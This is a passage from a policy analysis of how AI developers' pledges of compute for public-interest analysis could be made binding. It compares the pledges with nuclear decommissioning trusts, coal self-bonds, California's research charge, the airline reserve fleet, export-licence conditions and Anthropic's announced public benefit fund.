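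Most reactor owners build up the money gradually in a trust outside their control. They can't manage its investments from day to day, and the trust can't buy shares in them or in other reactor operators, except through broad funds. Before a reactor closes, its owner can spend only 3% of the minimum, and only on planning. Owners report the balance to the NRC every two years, or every year when closure is near. The NRC also accepts some alternatives, including a guarantee from a parent company that passes a financial test, so the rule still relies partly on companies' own promises.

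FirstEnergy Solutions, which owned four reactors, went bankrupt in March 2018. Its creditors couldn't take the money for decommissioning the reactors, because trusts held it for that purpose alone.

A trust can still hold too little money. After the stock market crash of 2008, the NRC asked the owners of 18 plants how they would make up shortfalls. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the NRC's formula with detailed estimates for 12 reactors and found that the formula produced amounts as low as 57% of the expected cost.

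The Vermont Yankee nuclear plant closed in December 2014, more than 17 years before its licence was due to expire. About $650 million was already safe in its trust, roughly half of the $1.24 billion its owner expected to spend on dismantling the plant, storing its used fuel and restoring the site. The shortfall threatened a long delay, because the owner planned to let the fund grow for decades before finishing the work. In 2019 the owner sold the plant to a demolition company that promised to finish by 2030.

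A 1977 federal law requires coal companies to post a bond that will pay for restoring mined land if they don't restore it themselves. As an easier option, the law lets states accept a company's own promise, called a self-bond, if the company has a record of solvency. A company could qualify with a good credit rating or by passing tests of its assets and debts.

In May 2015 Wyoming told Alpha Natural Resources, one of the country's largest coal companies, that it no longer qualified and had 90 days to find other backing for $411 million of clean-up. Alpha filed for bankruptcy before the 90 days were up. Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, which had self-bonds too, followed within nine months. Wyoming settled with all three for priority claims, which would be paid ahead of most other debts but covered only a fraction of the clean-up:

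| Company | Bankruptcy | Self-bonds in Wyoming | Priority claim | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | August 2015 | $411 million | $61 million | 15% |
| Arch | January 2016 | $486 million | $75 million | 15% |
| Peabody | April 2016 | $728 million | $127 million | 17% |

Wyoming's taxpayers didn't have to pay. All three companies reorganised, and by April 2017 they or their successors had replaced the Wyoming self-bonds with bonds from outside insurers. The state was partly lucky, since a buyer might not have wanted the mines. GAO recommended in 2018 that Congress end self-bonding.

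The tests measured whether a company could pay at the time, but Wyoming needed to know whether it could pay after coal prices collapsed. By the time Alpha failed its test, it couldn't afford the alternative. A compute pledge has a similar weakness, although the developer would lack willingness rather than money. Asking a developer for a trust fund once competition is intense would be like asking Alpha for $411 million in the summer of 2015. The developer has to transfer the resources while it still considers doing so a small sacrifice.

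### California's electricity research

A trust can pay for a clean-up that an engineer has already described, but public-interest analysis is more open-ended because somebody has to keep choosing the questions. California has been choosing them for electricity research since the late 1990s.

Until then, American utilities were regional monopolies that could recover the cost of research from their customers. As states prepared to let competitors in, utilities found it hard to justify research that would mainly help the public or a rival. GAO found that utilities across the country cut their research spending by about a third between 1993 and 1996. The competitive pressure was milder than in an AI race, but it likewise discouraged spending on research for the public's benefit.

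AB 1890, the 1996 law that opened California's electricity market, required customers of the three big private utilities to pay a charge that they couldn't avoid by switching supplier. From 1998 the charge raised $62.5 million a year for research. The utilities collected it but kept only a small part, for research on their own networks. The California Energy Commission, a state agency, spent about $62 million a year through the Public Interest Energy Research programme.

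Because every supplier's customers paid the same charge, no utility gained by cutting its contribution. The commission could also pay for work that no utility had much reason to do. For example, a utility that sells electricity gains little from more efficient plug-in power adapters, but the commission funded research on how much electricity they waste, which supported the state's efficiency standards for them.

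Spending the money well was harder than collecting it. The legislature required a panel of independent experts to review the programme in 2000 and 2001. The panel broadly supported the research but found that state rules on contracts and hiring slowed it down. Such delays would be worse for a trustee holding compute, because unused chip-hours can't be saved for later the way money can.

The legislature extended the charge to the end of 2011 but then didn't get the two-thirds majority needed to extend it again. At $62.5 million a year, 14 years of the charge come to $875 million. The state's utility regulator created a replacement, the Electric Program Investment Charge, worth $162 million a year from 2013. The Energy Commission spends 80% of it and the utilities spend the rest, which they may use only to demonstrate and deploy technology. Southern California Edison, one of the three utilities,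 challenged the regulator's power to impose the new charge and lost on appeal in 2014.

Evergreen Economics, a consultancy that evaluated the new programme in 2017, recommended setting clearer priorities and coordinating better with the people who might use the results. The regulator renewed the charge in 2020 for another ten years.

Lawmakers could create a similar charge for AI. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.29 billion, so a 2% charge on its customers' bills would have raised about $326 million. That is more than the cost of 2% of its compute in the same period, which was $179 million. An agency could spend the money on forecasts from any developer. But the charge would raise little from a developer that kept its best model for internal research and had few sales.

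California's charge also continued after utilities lost interest in research only because a second public body stepped in when the first one's authority expired. That left the charge vulnerable, as the court case showed. A law that creates a compute trust should probably let the charge continue until the legislature votes to end it, so that funding doesn't lapse if the legislature does nothing.

### Compute donated to American researchers

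The nearest thing in AI to California's programme is the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), through which the US government gives researchers access to computing, data and models. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched the pilot in January 2024 with ten other federal agencies and 25 partners from outside government. Four of the companies made these offers:

| Company | Offer | Main limit |
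|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $30 million of support, including $24 million of computing | Its own cloud service and software |
| Microsoft | $20 million of cloud credits | Its own cloud |
| OpenAI | Up to $1 million of model credits, and up to $250,000 for teaching | Research on safety, evaluation and effects on society; teaching at colleges that mainly serve minorities |
| Anthropic | Access to Claude | Ten researchers working on climate change |

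The three offers with a stated dollar value total $51.25 million. The developer in the opening example would owe almost four times as much each year. OpenAI's $1.25 million of credits would have cost it less than $200,000 to supply if its margin resembled Anthropic's, which is estimated at 85 cents on the dollar. But the credits supported research on safety and effects on society, which is close to public-interest analysis.

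Under its 20% pledge, OpenAI both supplied the compute and decided how to use it. The pilot separated these roles. Companies supplied the resources, and NSF and its partners chose the projects, usually giving each one an allocation for up to a year. A researcher who got Microsoft credits didn't have to compete with Microsoft's product teams for them every quarter. But the companies kept the chips. The credits were promises to run researchers' jobs later, so NSF still depended on the companies to honor them, and the words "up to" left OpenAI free to provide less than the stated amount.

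NSF said in 2025 that the pilot had supported more than 400 projects. That number doesn't show how much of Microsoft's $20 million or OpenAI's $1 million those projects used, since one might have run for a year on hundreds of chips while another spent $50 on test questions. An unused credit costs the company nothing, so a developer could earn praise for a large gift that few people managed to use. For each donor, a trustee should publish every quarter how much it received, how much it allocated and how much recipients used. The usage figures would also show whether application forms or awkward software were keeping ministries away.

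Before the pilot began, Heim and Anderljung (2022) warned its planners in *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* that computing power alone wouldn't be enough. The two, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, expected the best models to come mainly from private companies, which would increasingly refuse to let others download them. Researchers would then have to send questions to models on the companies' own computers through an application programming interface (API).

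The costs supported their argument. They estimated that the computing to train PaLM, then Google's leading language model, cost $9 million to $23 million. They also estimated that a well-known study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, had probably needed fewer than 10,000 short questions, which would have cost about $24. An academic with a modest budget could therefore do useful work on the best model, but only if its owner allowed it.

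Heim and Anderljung therefore proposed letting researchers spend their computing budgets on models that other organisations host. They thought private companies might be especially hard to persuade, because of worries about trade secrets and misuse, and suggested that the government could pay them to take part. The pilot did include some access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but an offer to ten climate researchers is much narrower than a general right to use the newest model.

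### Anthropic's public benefit fund

Anthropic announced a far larger transfer on October 18, 2026, though of shares, not compute. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), it commits 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. The fund might give to charities or pay money directly to particular groups, such as workers who lose out to AI. It cannot use its shares for lobbying or political giving.

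Anthropic (2026) announced that its stock market offering closed on November 20 at $83 a share. WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* put the company's market value at $1.5 trillion, which would make the 5% worth $75 billion. The report still described the fund as something Anthropic "plans", so the shares don't appear to have been transferred yet.

A fund that size could easily pay for public-interest analysis. At the rate of the first half of 2026, 2% of Anthropic's compute costs about $360 million a year, less than 0.5% of $75 billion. But the fund couldn't quickly turn its whole stake into cash, because it would hold about 900 million shares, and the entire offering, a record, was 1.127 billion.

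Anthropic also says that roughly 20% of its shares will go to public purposes. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*, that figure includes the seven co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity and a scheme that matches employees' donations. Only the 5% stake would go into the fund.

#### Who could say no to Anthropic?

The fund will be a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic wholly owns. An LLC is a separate legal entity, but its owner normally chooses its managers and can change its rules. A trustee is useful because it can refuse to give the assets back to the donor. Unless Anthropic limits its own powers over the fund, nobody at the fund will be able to refuse Anthropic.

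Anthropic chose an LLC so it could switch between forms of giving. That is a reasonable aim, since a charity would find it harder to pay individuals. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, described the drawbacks in The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*. The company keeps control of decisions, and transparency is voluntary. A private foundation has to distribute about 5% of its assets each year, which on $75 billion would be $3.75 billion, but an LLC doesn't have to distribute anything.

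Using the company's own shares weakens the transfer further. When a company places them in a subsidiary it wholly owns, its other shareholders haven't yet given anything up, because they still own everything the subsidiary owns. Delaware law doesn't let the subsidiary vote those shares. The shareholders give something up when the fund sells the shares or gives them to an outsider. Boston 25 News reported that Anthropic likewise can claim a tax deduction only once the shares reach a public charity. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told the outlet that the announcement was more an intention than "an act now".

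| | Nuclear trust | Coal self-bond | Anthropic's fund, as announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the assets | An outside trustee | The coal company | An LLC that Anthropic wholly owns |
| What backs the promise | A mix of investments, almost none in reactor operators | The company's own finances | Anthropic's own shares |
| Can the company take them back? | No, it can only spend them on decommissioning | It never gave them up | Probably, as sole owner |
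| What it has to pay for | Dismantling a particular reactor | Restoring a particular mine | No fixed amount or project |

On these terms the fund is closer to a self-bond than to a nuclear trust. It still has some value because Anthropic would attract a lot of criticism if it emptied a fund it had announced just before selling shares to the public. But the prospect of criticism was also the protection OpenAI's 20% pledge had.

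Anthropic has one safeguard that the coal companies lacked. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, can elect a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Neil "Buddy" Shah, who comes from global health, chairs the trust. A board that the trust has mostly chosen might refuse to raid the fund, but it would also be running a company under competitive pressure, and the announced terms give the trustees no veto over the fund.

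The two conditions in the announcement add less protection than they seem to. From the offering onwards, the co-founders together have 50.1% of the votes on general matters, so they could pass the stockholder approval themselves if it went to an ordinary vote after the offering. The extra 2% is at the board's discretion, so nobody is entitled to it, and in October Anthropic hadn't disclosed the baseline. The first increase would come at $2.25 trillion if the baseline were $1.5 trillion, or at $4.5 trillion if it were $3 trillion.

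Anthropic has promised more details of the fund's governance, so it could still fix most of these problems. It could give the shares outright to an independent charity. OpenAI's nonprofit, by comparison, is at least a separate body that two attorneys general supervise. Or Anthropic could keep the LLC but write a minimum yearly payment into its terms, require an outsider's consent to any return of shares, and let the Long-Term Benefit Trust appoint the managers.

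Even with independent managers, the fund would benefit if Anthropic won the race, because its shares would be worth more. A public body that relied on the fund for its budget might hesitate to publish a forecast that Anthropic's next model was dangerous. The NRC bars reactor trusts from owning the operator's shares, which protects them from losing their money when the operator fails. In AI, the same ban would also protect the trustee's judgement. The managers could phase out the fund's Anthropic shares by selling a fixed number each month and buying other investments.

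### What a trustee should hold

The other options are cash, chips, reserved cloud capacity and access rights to the developer's newest model, and each protects the ministry from a different danger.

**Cash** is the simplest resource to hand over. The trustee can invest it, audit it and spend it with any developer, including a rival of the one that paid. Compute may become expensive, though, just when the ministry needs it. A trustee with $200 million can buy 100 million chip-hours at $2 each, but only about 33 million if a race raises the price to $6. Token prices have fallen steeply for a given quality of answer, so cash should buy plenty of use of last year's models. But a developer that is rationing its best model may not sell access to it at any price the trustee can pay.

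**Chips** don't have that problem, and they are the hardest asset for a developer to take back, because it would have to remove them from another organization's building. A developer with a million chip-hours a day would hand over about 840 chips to meet a 2% pledge. Electricity for those chips would cost under $1 million a year, at 1.5 kilowatts each and eight cents per kilowatt-hour, and the building and the engineers would cost more than the electricity.

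But chips age, and the developer keeps buying new ones. If its compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a single transfer of 2% of its compute will be only 0.13% of the total after three years. To maintain the 2% share, the developer would have to hand over 2% of every new batch of chips. This would also let the trustee spot a shortfall as soon as a transfer failed to arrive.

**Reserved cloud capacity** is a prepaid right to a set number of chip-hours from a company such as Amazon or Google. The trustee locks in the price, and the provider handles repairs. If the trustee pays $200 million for 100 million hours and the price then triples, it still has 100 million hours. The contract can also require the provider to move the trustee to newer chips as it installs them. Cloud companies usually sell such commitments for one to three years, so the trustee would then have to renew at whatever price the AI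 race had led to.

Once its capacity has tripled in value, the trustee may be tempted to sell its compute hours for $600 million, reasoning that the money would buy more analysis later. The most eager buyer would probably be the developer that had paid for the hours, which would then have its pledged compute back for its own research. The trust's rules should forbid any sale to a developer, directly or through a broker.

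#### Chips without a model

A trustee with chips or cloud capacity still needs a model to run on them, and it couldn't realistically train one. Meta reported using 30.84 million chip-hours to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024. With 20,000 hours a day on the same type of chip, the trustee would need more than four years to repeat that, and the ministry would get no forecasts in the meantime.

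The alternative is an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. In late 2024, Epoch AI estimated that such models were about a year behind the best closed models. In October 2025, using a different measure that combines many benchmarks, it estimated an average gap of about three months. Both estimates compare only models that the public can use, so they leave out any better model that a developer is keeping for its own research.

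A three-month-old model may be good enough for a weekly virus forecast. The lag matters more when the ministry needs to understand what the newest models can do, or when it is negotiating with a company whose own analysts use a better model. It would also matter more if AI began to speed up its own development, because models would then improve more in three months. The supply of open-weight models also depends on companies that can stop publishing them at any time.

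However, open-weight models have an advantage for some work. Once the trustee has downloaded one, its developer can't withdraw it, change it or read the questions put to it. A ministry that wants a confidential estimate of what would happen if its AI supplier failed might prefer a slightly worse model that the supplier doesn't run.

Access rights to the developer's newest model would close the gap. But they are also the easiest asset for the developer to take back, because it handles every request and could slow the service down or cut it off. A trustee that holds only access rights has the same problem as a ministry with a contract.

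| Asset | Rising compute prices | Ageing hardware | Access to the newest model | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Exposed | Not affected | Only if somebody will sell it | No |
| Chips | Protected | Exposed | No | No |
| Reserved cloud capacity | Protected until it expires | Protected if the contract covers upgrades | No | No, but the provider could |
| Access rights | Protected if they specify an amount | Protected if they specify speed | Yes | Yes |

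#### Combining capacity and access

The developer could instead give the trustee a copy of the model, as software companies sometimes leave their code with a third party in case they go out of business. The developer would have good reason to object, because a small trust is unlikely to match a large company's security, and anyone who stole the copy would have the developer's most valuable asset.

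Cloud companies offer a way around this. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already sell access to Claude through their own platforms. A trustee could reserve capacity with one of them and hold a prepaid licence to run the developer's newest model there. The trustee would control the hours, and the model would stay on systems that the developer already trusts. To cut the ministry off, the developer would have to ask the cloud company to turn away a customer that had already paid, so the ministry would know the same day. But Amazon and Google are investors in Anthropic, so the licence should make them liable to the trustee if they agree to such a request.

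The licence would need to define "newest" carefully. If the definition covered only models on sale, the developer could keep its best model for internal research and leave the ministry with the previous version. The definition could also include any model that the developer's automated researchers, or more than a few hundred of its staff, have used for 30 days. The developer may argue that such a model isn't yet safe for outsiders. An independent evaluator could decide whether it is, and the developer could owe the ministry extra hours on the older model while it waits.

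The trustee should also keep some cash, perhaps enough for six months of analysis. If the developer revoked the licence, the ministry could then use a rival's model for its forecasts during the legal dispute. The ministry should test this switch in advance by sending a tenth of its questions to another developer's model every month and scoring both models' answers.

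## Airlines' reserve capacity and other conditions on government business

American airlines have pledged a share of their planes to the military since the 1950s without handing any to a trustee. An airline joins the Civil Reserve Air Fleet (CRAF) by signing a contract to supply aircraft and crews in an emergency. In return, it can compete for the military's ordinary transport work. In 2024 the fleet had 441 aircraft from 27 airlines, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and it carried more than 90% of the military's passengers and 40% of its cargo day to day.

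*The Civil Reserve Air Fleet and Operation Desert Shield/Desert Storm* (Chenoweth, 1993) traces the programme to the start of the Korean War, when the military had too few transport planes and lost time arranging contracts with airlines. The programme's contracts settle the terms before the military needs the planes.

### How a pledge earns business

An airline must show that it can do the work before it joins. It needs a year of comparable commercial service, according to *Civil Reserve Air Fleet*, a fact sheet from Air Mobility Command, the Air Force command that runs the programme. Military inspectors then examine the airline's planes, training, crews and maintenance. After it joins, they review its safety, finances and performance every six months, and sometimes ride in the cockpit.

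The airline must then pledge at least 30% of its suitable passenger planes and 15% of its suitable cargo planes, with four crews for each plane, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006). Another version of Air Mobility Command's fact sheet sets the passenger minimum at 40%. An airline can't meet the minimum with small jets that the military doesn't want, because only suitable planes count toward it. The military also doesn't let an airline pledge its whole fleet, to keep it from depending too heavily on government work.

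Airlines that pledge more capacity get a larger share of the government's business. Chenoweth reports that wide-body cargo jets earned the most, and that airlines could pool their pledges and divide the work among themselves. Similarly, a cloud company with plenty of chips could team up with a developer that has a better model.

Airlines that join CRAF become eligible for substantial government business. Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires the military, with narrow exceptions, to use CRAF members for flights on suitable aircraft between the United States and other countries. AFCEA, an association for military communications, lists a contract for such flights worth up to $4.0 billion from October 2024 to September 2026. Airlines that want to carry civilian federal employees must also join, or get a letter confirming that their planes are unsuitable, according to a notice reproduced by G2Xchange.

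The military activates the reserve fleet in stages. Stage I is for small crises and disaster relief, Stage II for a major war and Stage III for national mobilisation. In 2003 Stage III covered 927 aircraft, about 15% of the country's commercial fleet, according to Government Executive's *Defense taps commercial aircraft for Middle East deployments* (2003). The military has never activated Stage III. The head of US Transportation Command can activate a stage, with the defence secretary's approval, when volunteer airlines can't supply enough planes. Airlines then have 24 to 72 hours to get their planes and crews ready.

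The military pays for the flights. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *August 17, 1990*, it spent $1.4 billion on 5,460 missions in 1990 and 1991, which works out to about $256,000 per mission. Air Mobility Command later guaranteed at least 12 hours of use a day for each activated plane, and at least seven days for a Stage I activation.

An airline can turn down a mission if the operational risk is too high. If it refuses for any other reason, it breaks its contract, and the military can give its future peacetime flights to a competitor. This is much easier than proving in court what a plane the airline failed to provide was worth.

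### The three activations

The military has activated the fleet three times:

| | 1990–91 | 2003 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | Gulf War | Build-up to the Iraq war | Evacuation from Afghanistan |
| Highest stage | II | I | I |
| Aircraft activated | 38, then 116 | 47, with another 31 authorised | 18 |
| Approximate duration | Nine months | Four months | A few weeks |

In August 1990 the Pentagon called up planes from 16 airlines, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). A Federal Express executive complained that the military couldn't keep expecting such complex companies to respond at short notice.

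Chenoweth reports that commercial insurers immediately cancelled many airlines' policies when the military activated the fleet. Government insurance had gaps, including accidents during refuelling, and a new wide-body plane cost more than $100 million. Several airlines said insurance problems had kept them from volunteering more planes earlier. An AI developer might likewise hesitate to supply a flood forecast if it could be sued over a needless evacuation, so a compute pledge should settle in advance who would be liable.

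Late in 1990 the military asked the airlines about activating Stage II. The airlines wanted to wait, because Christmas was their busiest season for parcels and the military wanted their cargo planes. Some of the people Chenoweth interviewed thought lobbying had helped prevent a December activation. The military replied that it hadn't needed the extra cargo planes until January, when it activated them. Of the 116 planes activated, 60 were passenger planes that didn't have to report until after the war, when the military used some of them to bring troops home.

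The 2003 activation met less resistance. FlightGlobal reports that the military called up 47 passenger planes but held off on 31 cargo planes because volunteers were meeting the demand. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Readies Plans to Recruit Civilian Aircraft*, airlines had more than 900 planes in storage during a slump in air travel and worried more about the war's effect on ticket sales than about the call-up. In 2021 the activated planes carried evacuees onward from bases outside Afghanistan, so the airlines didn't have to fly into Kabul.

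### Would the bargain work for compute?

Airlines that pledge reserve capacity get government business every year, whether or not there is a war. A developer could also get regular government business in return for a compute pledge, but this might not be much of a reward. Military charters help an airline fill planes that would otherwise be empty, whereas a developer whose customers already want more compute than it has gains nothing by selling some to the government at the price other customers would pay.

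The government would therefore have to pay extra. Keeping a 2% pledge costs the developer in the opening example $600 million a year during a race. If the government paid 20% more than other customers, it would have to buy $3 billion of services a year from that developer to cover that cost. The airlines' contract is worth about $2 billion a year for the whole industry.

The incentive also works only if the developer can win the business. In 2002 GAO warned that the airlines' incentives might be losing their effect. Boeing 747s flew 94% of the 946 cargo missions it examined, so airlines without 747s had little chance of getting that work. A developer without clearance for classified projects could face the same problem.

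Planes are also easy to count. An inspector can check a plane's registration number and ask to see its four crews, and it is obvious when a plane doesn't arrive on the day it is needed. Chips can be counted too, but an inspector can't see what they are being used for, so a ministry would have to meter the service it receives.

The biggest difference is how often the public needs the pledged capacity. The three activations lasted about 14 months in nearly 75 years, or 1.6% of the time. An airline that lost 30% of its capacity on every one of those days would have lost about 0.5% on average over the whole period. The true figure is much lower, because the military took only some of the planes and paid for the flights. A developer that supplies 2% of its compute free of charge every day gives up at least four times as large a share of its capacity.

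Timing would also be a bigger problem for AI developers than for airlines. War usually reduces demand for air travel, so the military tends to want passenger planes when airlines can spare them. Cargo was an exception at Christmas 1990, when the airlines needed their planes and asked for a delay. A developer racing to automate AI research would need its compute throughout the race.

In March 2020, the US government, companies and universities formed a consortium to give researchers computing time for work on COVID-19. It grew to 43 members and supported more than 100 projects, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021). But the members had no formal agreement, which limited the work to research that could be published openly, and the diverted computing delayed other scientific projects. According to OODA Loop, the council proposed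 a permanent reserve with terms agreed in advance and cited the Civil Reserve Air Fleet (CRAF) as a model.

The Space Force has copied CRAF for satellite services. These are closer to inference than planes are, because the military buys a service it can't store. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force’s Commercial Reserve Fleet Moves Out of Pilot Phase* reports that the Space Force planned to award its next contracts in 2026. Space Intel Report's *CASR* reported that November that the effort had started small and would get harder.

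SCSP, a US think tank on technology and national security, has proposed a similar reserve of compute for the Pentagon. It points to the first 38 days of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran, when daily token use on one military AI system rose 4,425% to a peak of 20 billion. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, that peak would cost $200,000 a day, or $73 million if it lasted a year. The $200 million of compute in the opening example would be worth about $1.4 billion at Anthropic's average revenue per dollar of compute, so a year at that peak would use about a twentieth of it. Military targeting isn't public-interest analysis, but the comparison suggests that a modest pledge could cover a very large surge.

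A compute pledge could combine a small daily supply with a larger reserve. For example, a developer could provide 1% of its compute all year, and a public official could raise this to 5% for 30 days during a declared emergency. With an annual compute budget of $10 billion, each activation would take about $33 million of additional compute. The government could pay for this extra compute, as the military pays airlines, while the daily 1% would remain free. The developer shouldn't decide what counts as an emergency, and it should practise supplying the extra compute at least once a year.

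### Putting the government's orders first

The government can also obtain a company's services without a pledge. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that forms part of CRAF's legal basis, lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defense and to fill them before other orders. Congress has expanded the definition of "national defense" to include emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. The government pays for what it orders, and the law protects a company from claims by customers whose orders it delays to comply.

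A health ministry's forecast of a dangerous epidemic could probably qualify, but an estimate of who would lose money under a benefits bill almost certainly couldn't. The law would therefore cover part of what a compute pledge is for, mainly during emergencies.

To use it for inference, the government would have to specify the model, the number of tokens, the speed and the delivery date in its order. The Commerce Department's rules also let a company reject an order for something it makes only for its own use and hasn't supplied to anyone in the previous two years, so a developer could refuse an order for a model that it keeps for internal research.

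The developer could also fill the order by making other customers wait, without taking any compute from its own research. To get a fixed share of total compute, the government would probably need the Act's separate power to allocate materials, services and facilities, which presidents have rarely used since the Cold War. Most of the Act's powers also lapse unless Congress renews them.

The criminal penalty for wilfully disobeying an order is a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for an AI company, but an executive may take the prison term seriously, and the government can ask a court to order compliance. This may be enough for a short emergency, but repeated compulsory orders would be a clumsy way to buy years of routine forecasts that the developer had already promised to give.

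### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government can use procurement more harshly than it does in the CRAF contracts. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic didn't allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but in early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use them for any lawful purpose.

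Defence secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline of February 27 and threatened either to invoke the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the limits or to declare Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused and pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was essential and the second that it was dangerous.

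About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. After the deadline passed, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

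The contract itself gave the Pentagon little leverage. At its revenue rate in the first half of 2026, Anthropic would take in about $65 billion over two years, and the contract's $200 million would be 0.3% of that. The designation was more dangerous because it could scare away defence contractors and other businesses. Anthropic's finance chief told the court that the government's actions could cost the company billions of dollars in 2026.

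Even so, Anthropic kept its limits and went on to a record stock market offering. The San Francisco judge had blocked part of the punishment, so the case is imperfect evidence of what a developer can withstand. But it suggests that the threat of losing federal contracts wouldn't by itself make a successful developer give up valuable compute. The threat would matter more to a smaller developer, and it could matter more to all developers if military spending on AI grows. SCSP notes that the Pentagon has asked for nearly $30 billion for AI infrastructure in the 2027 budget year, although much of that could go to chips instead of developers' services.

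The dispute also shows how officials might misuse a compute condition. If a defence official could waive the 2% that a developer owed the public, the official could offer the waiver in exchange for looser limits on surveillance. Congress should therefore write the condition into law for every large supplier, as it did for airlines, and have a separate agency check delivery. The developer could still refuse the contract, but no official could privately change its terms.

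### Tax breaks that a state can take back

Developers depend on state and local governments for places to build, which they find harder to replace than a Pentagon contract. Local opposition disrupted at least 45 data-centre projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Data Center Watch figures cited in *OpenAI promises greater transparency in data centre deals after backlash* (Bass, 2026). *Η OpenAI δεσμεύεται για διαφάνεια στα νέα data centers της* (InfoCom, 2026) reports that in November voters in ten states sided against data-centre development on 40 of 41 local measures.

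Two days after those votes, OpenAI publicly promised to pay the full cost of its data centres' electricity and grid connections, and to avoid confidentiality agreements with officials, apart from narrow protections for sensitive information. *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI would publish terms for each site, which it calls a local compact, along with annual updates. OpenAI also promised financial guarantees before major spending begins, so that other electricity customers don't pay if it cancels a project.

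The site-by-site terms apply to new data centres that OpenAI both owns and operates. A site it leases from another company could fall outside them, which is a large gap for a developer that rents much of its compute.

OpenAI wants lawmakers to make some of these practices compulsory. Its policy proposals also call for tax incentives to carry measurable obligations, and for governments to recover the incentives from companies that don't meet them. A state could use such a clawback to enforce a compute pledge. In 2024, OpenAI itself suggested that states subsidising AI infrastructure could require a share of the new compute for their public universities, as SiliconANGLE (2024) reported.

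The size of a clawback depends on how the state writes it. Suppose a state exempts $20 billion of chips from a 6% sales tax, which saves the developer $1.2 billion, and in return requires 2% of the site's compute for public-interest analysis for ten years. Suppose also that the site has as much compute as the developer in the opening example, so that breaking the pledge for a year is worth $600 million.

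| What the state recovers after one missed year | Amount | Expected cost if the chance of recovery is one in two |
|---|---|---|
| One year's share of the exemption | $120 million | $60 million |
| The whole exemption | $1.2 billion | $600 million |

The first clause wouldn't deter the developer, and the second would only match its gain. A developer that returns only the tax break has had an interest-free loan, so the state should add interest and a penalty. It should also hold a bank guarantee for the money, in case the company that signed the agreement is a subsidiary with no assets.

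A state that pays only after the developer delivers doesn't have to recover the money if the developer fails. In 2017 Wisconsin offered the electronics maker Foxconn nearly $3 billion, mostly in tax credits tied to investment and 13,000 jobs. Foxconn missed its early hiring targets, so the state withheld the credits, and in 2021 the two sides agreed on a new deal worth up to $80 million. But local governments had already spent heavily on land and roads, and withholding the credits could not recover that money.

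A data centre also gives the state leverage over the developer that a promise about chips does not. The developer can move its chips elsewhere but not the building or its grid connection, which are the kind of specialised investment Williamson described. The developer will want a new tax exemption each time it replaces the chips. If the state grants each exemption only after the university or health department confirms that it has received its compute, the developer will have a recurring reason to keep delivering, much as an airline does when it wants next year's military flights.

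## Conditions on export licences for AI chips

The federal government has recurring leverage over many data centres abroad, because each time they buy more American AI chips, the sale needs an export licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. The exporter applies, naming the chips, the buyer and the intended use. Officials from several departments review the application, and BIS can refuse it or attach conditions.

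AI developers seldom hold export licences, because the exporter is usually a chip seller such as Nvidia or a company that builds servers. If OpenAI rents chips in Abu Dhabi, the duties fall on whoever shipped them and whoever runs the data centre. However, a cloud company is itself the exporter when it ships chips to its own foreign data centre, as Microsoft did in the United Arab Emirates.

The maximum penalties are large enough to enforce a compute pledge. BIS can revoke a licence and impose a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction, so a company that broke a condition on $1 billion of chips could owe $2 billion. In practice BIS settles for much less. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for about $1.1 billion of unlicensed exports to the Chinese company Huawei.

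Since November 19, 2026, the duty has also applied after the chips are delivered. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a data centre's owner or operator to get a licence if it starts renting a lot of computing power to companies based in China or other restricted countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this applies even to an operator that took no part in the original sale. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed, or about 760 Nvidia H200 chips. The rule is about security, but a licence term reserving compute for the public would also have to bind operators after delivery, since they could otherwise accept the term and then ignore it.

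### Nvidia's sales to China

In August 2025, Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from selling the H20 in China, in return for licences. The H20 was a slower chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits, and the government had blocked its sale that April. Later in August, Nvidia told investors that the government still hadn't published a rule to put the payment into effect. Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October, of which the US government's 15% would have been about $7.5 million.

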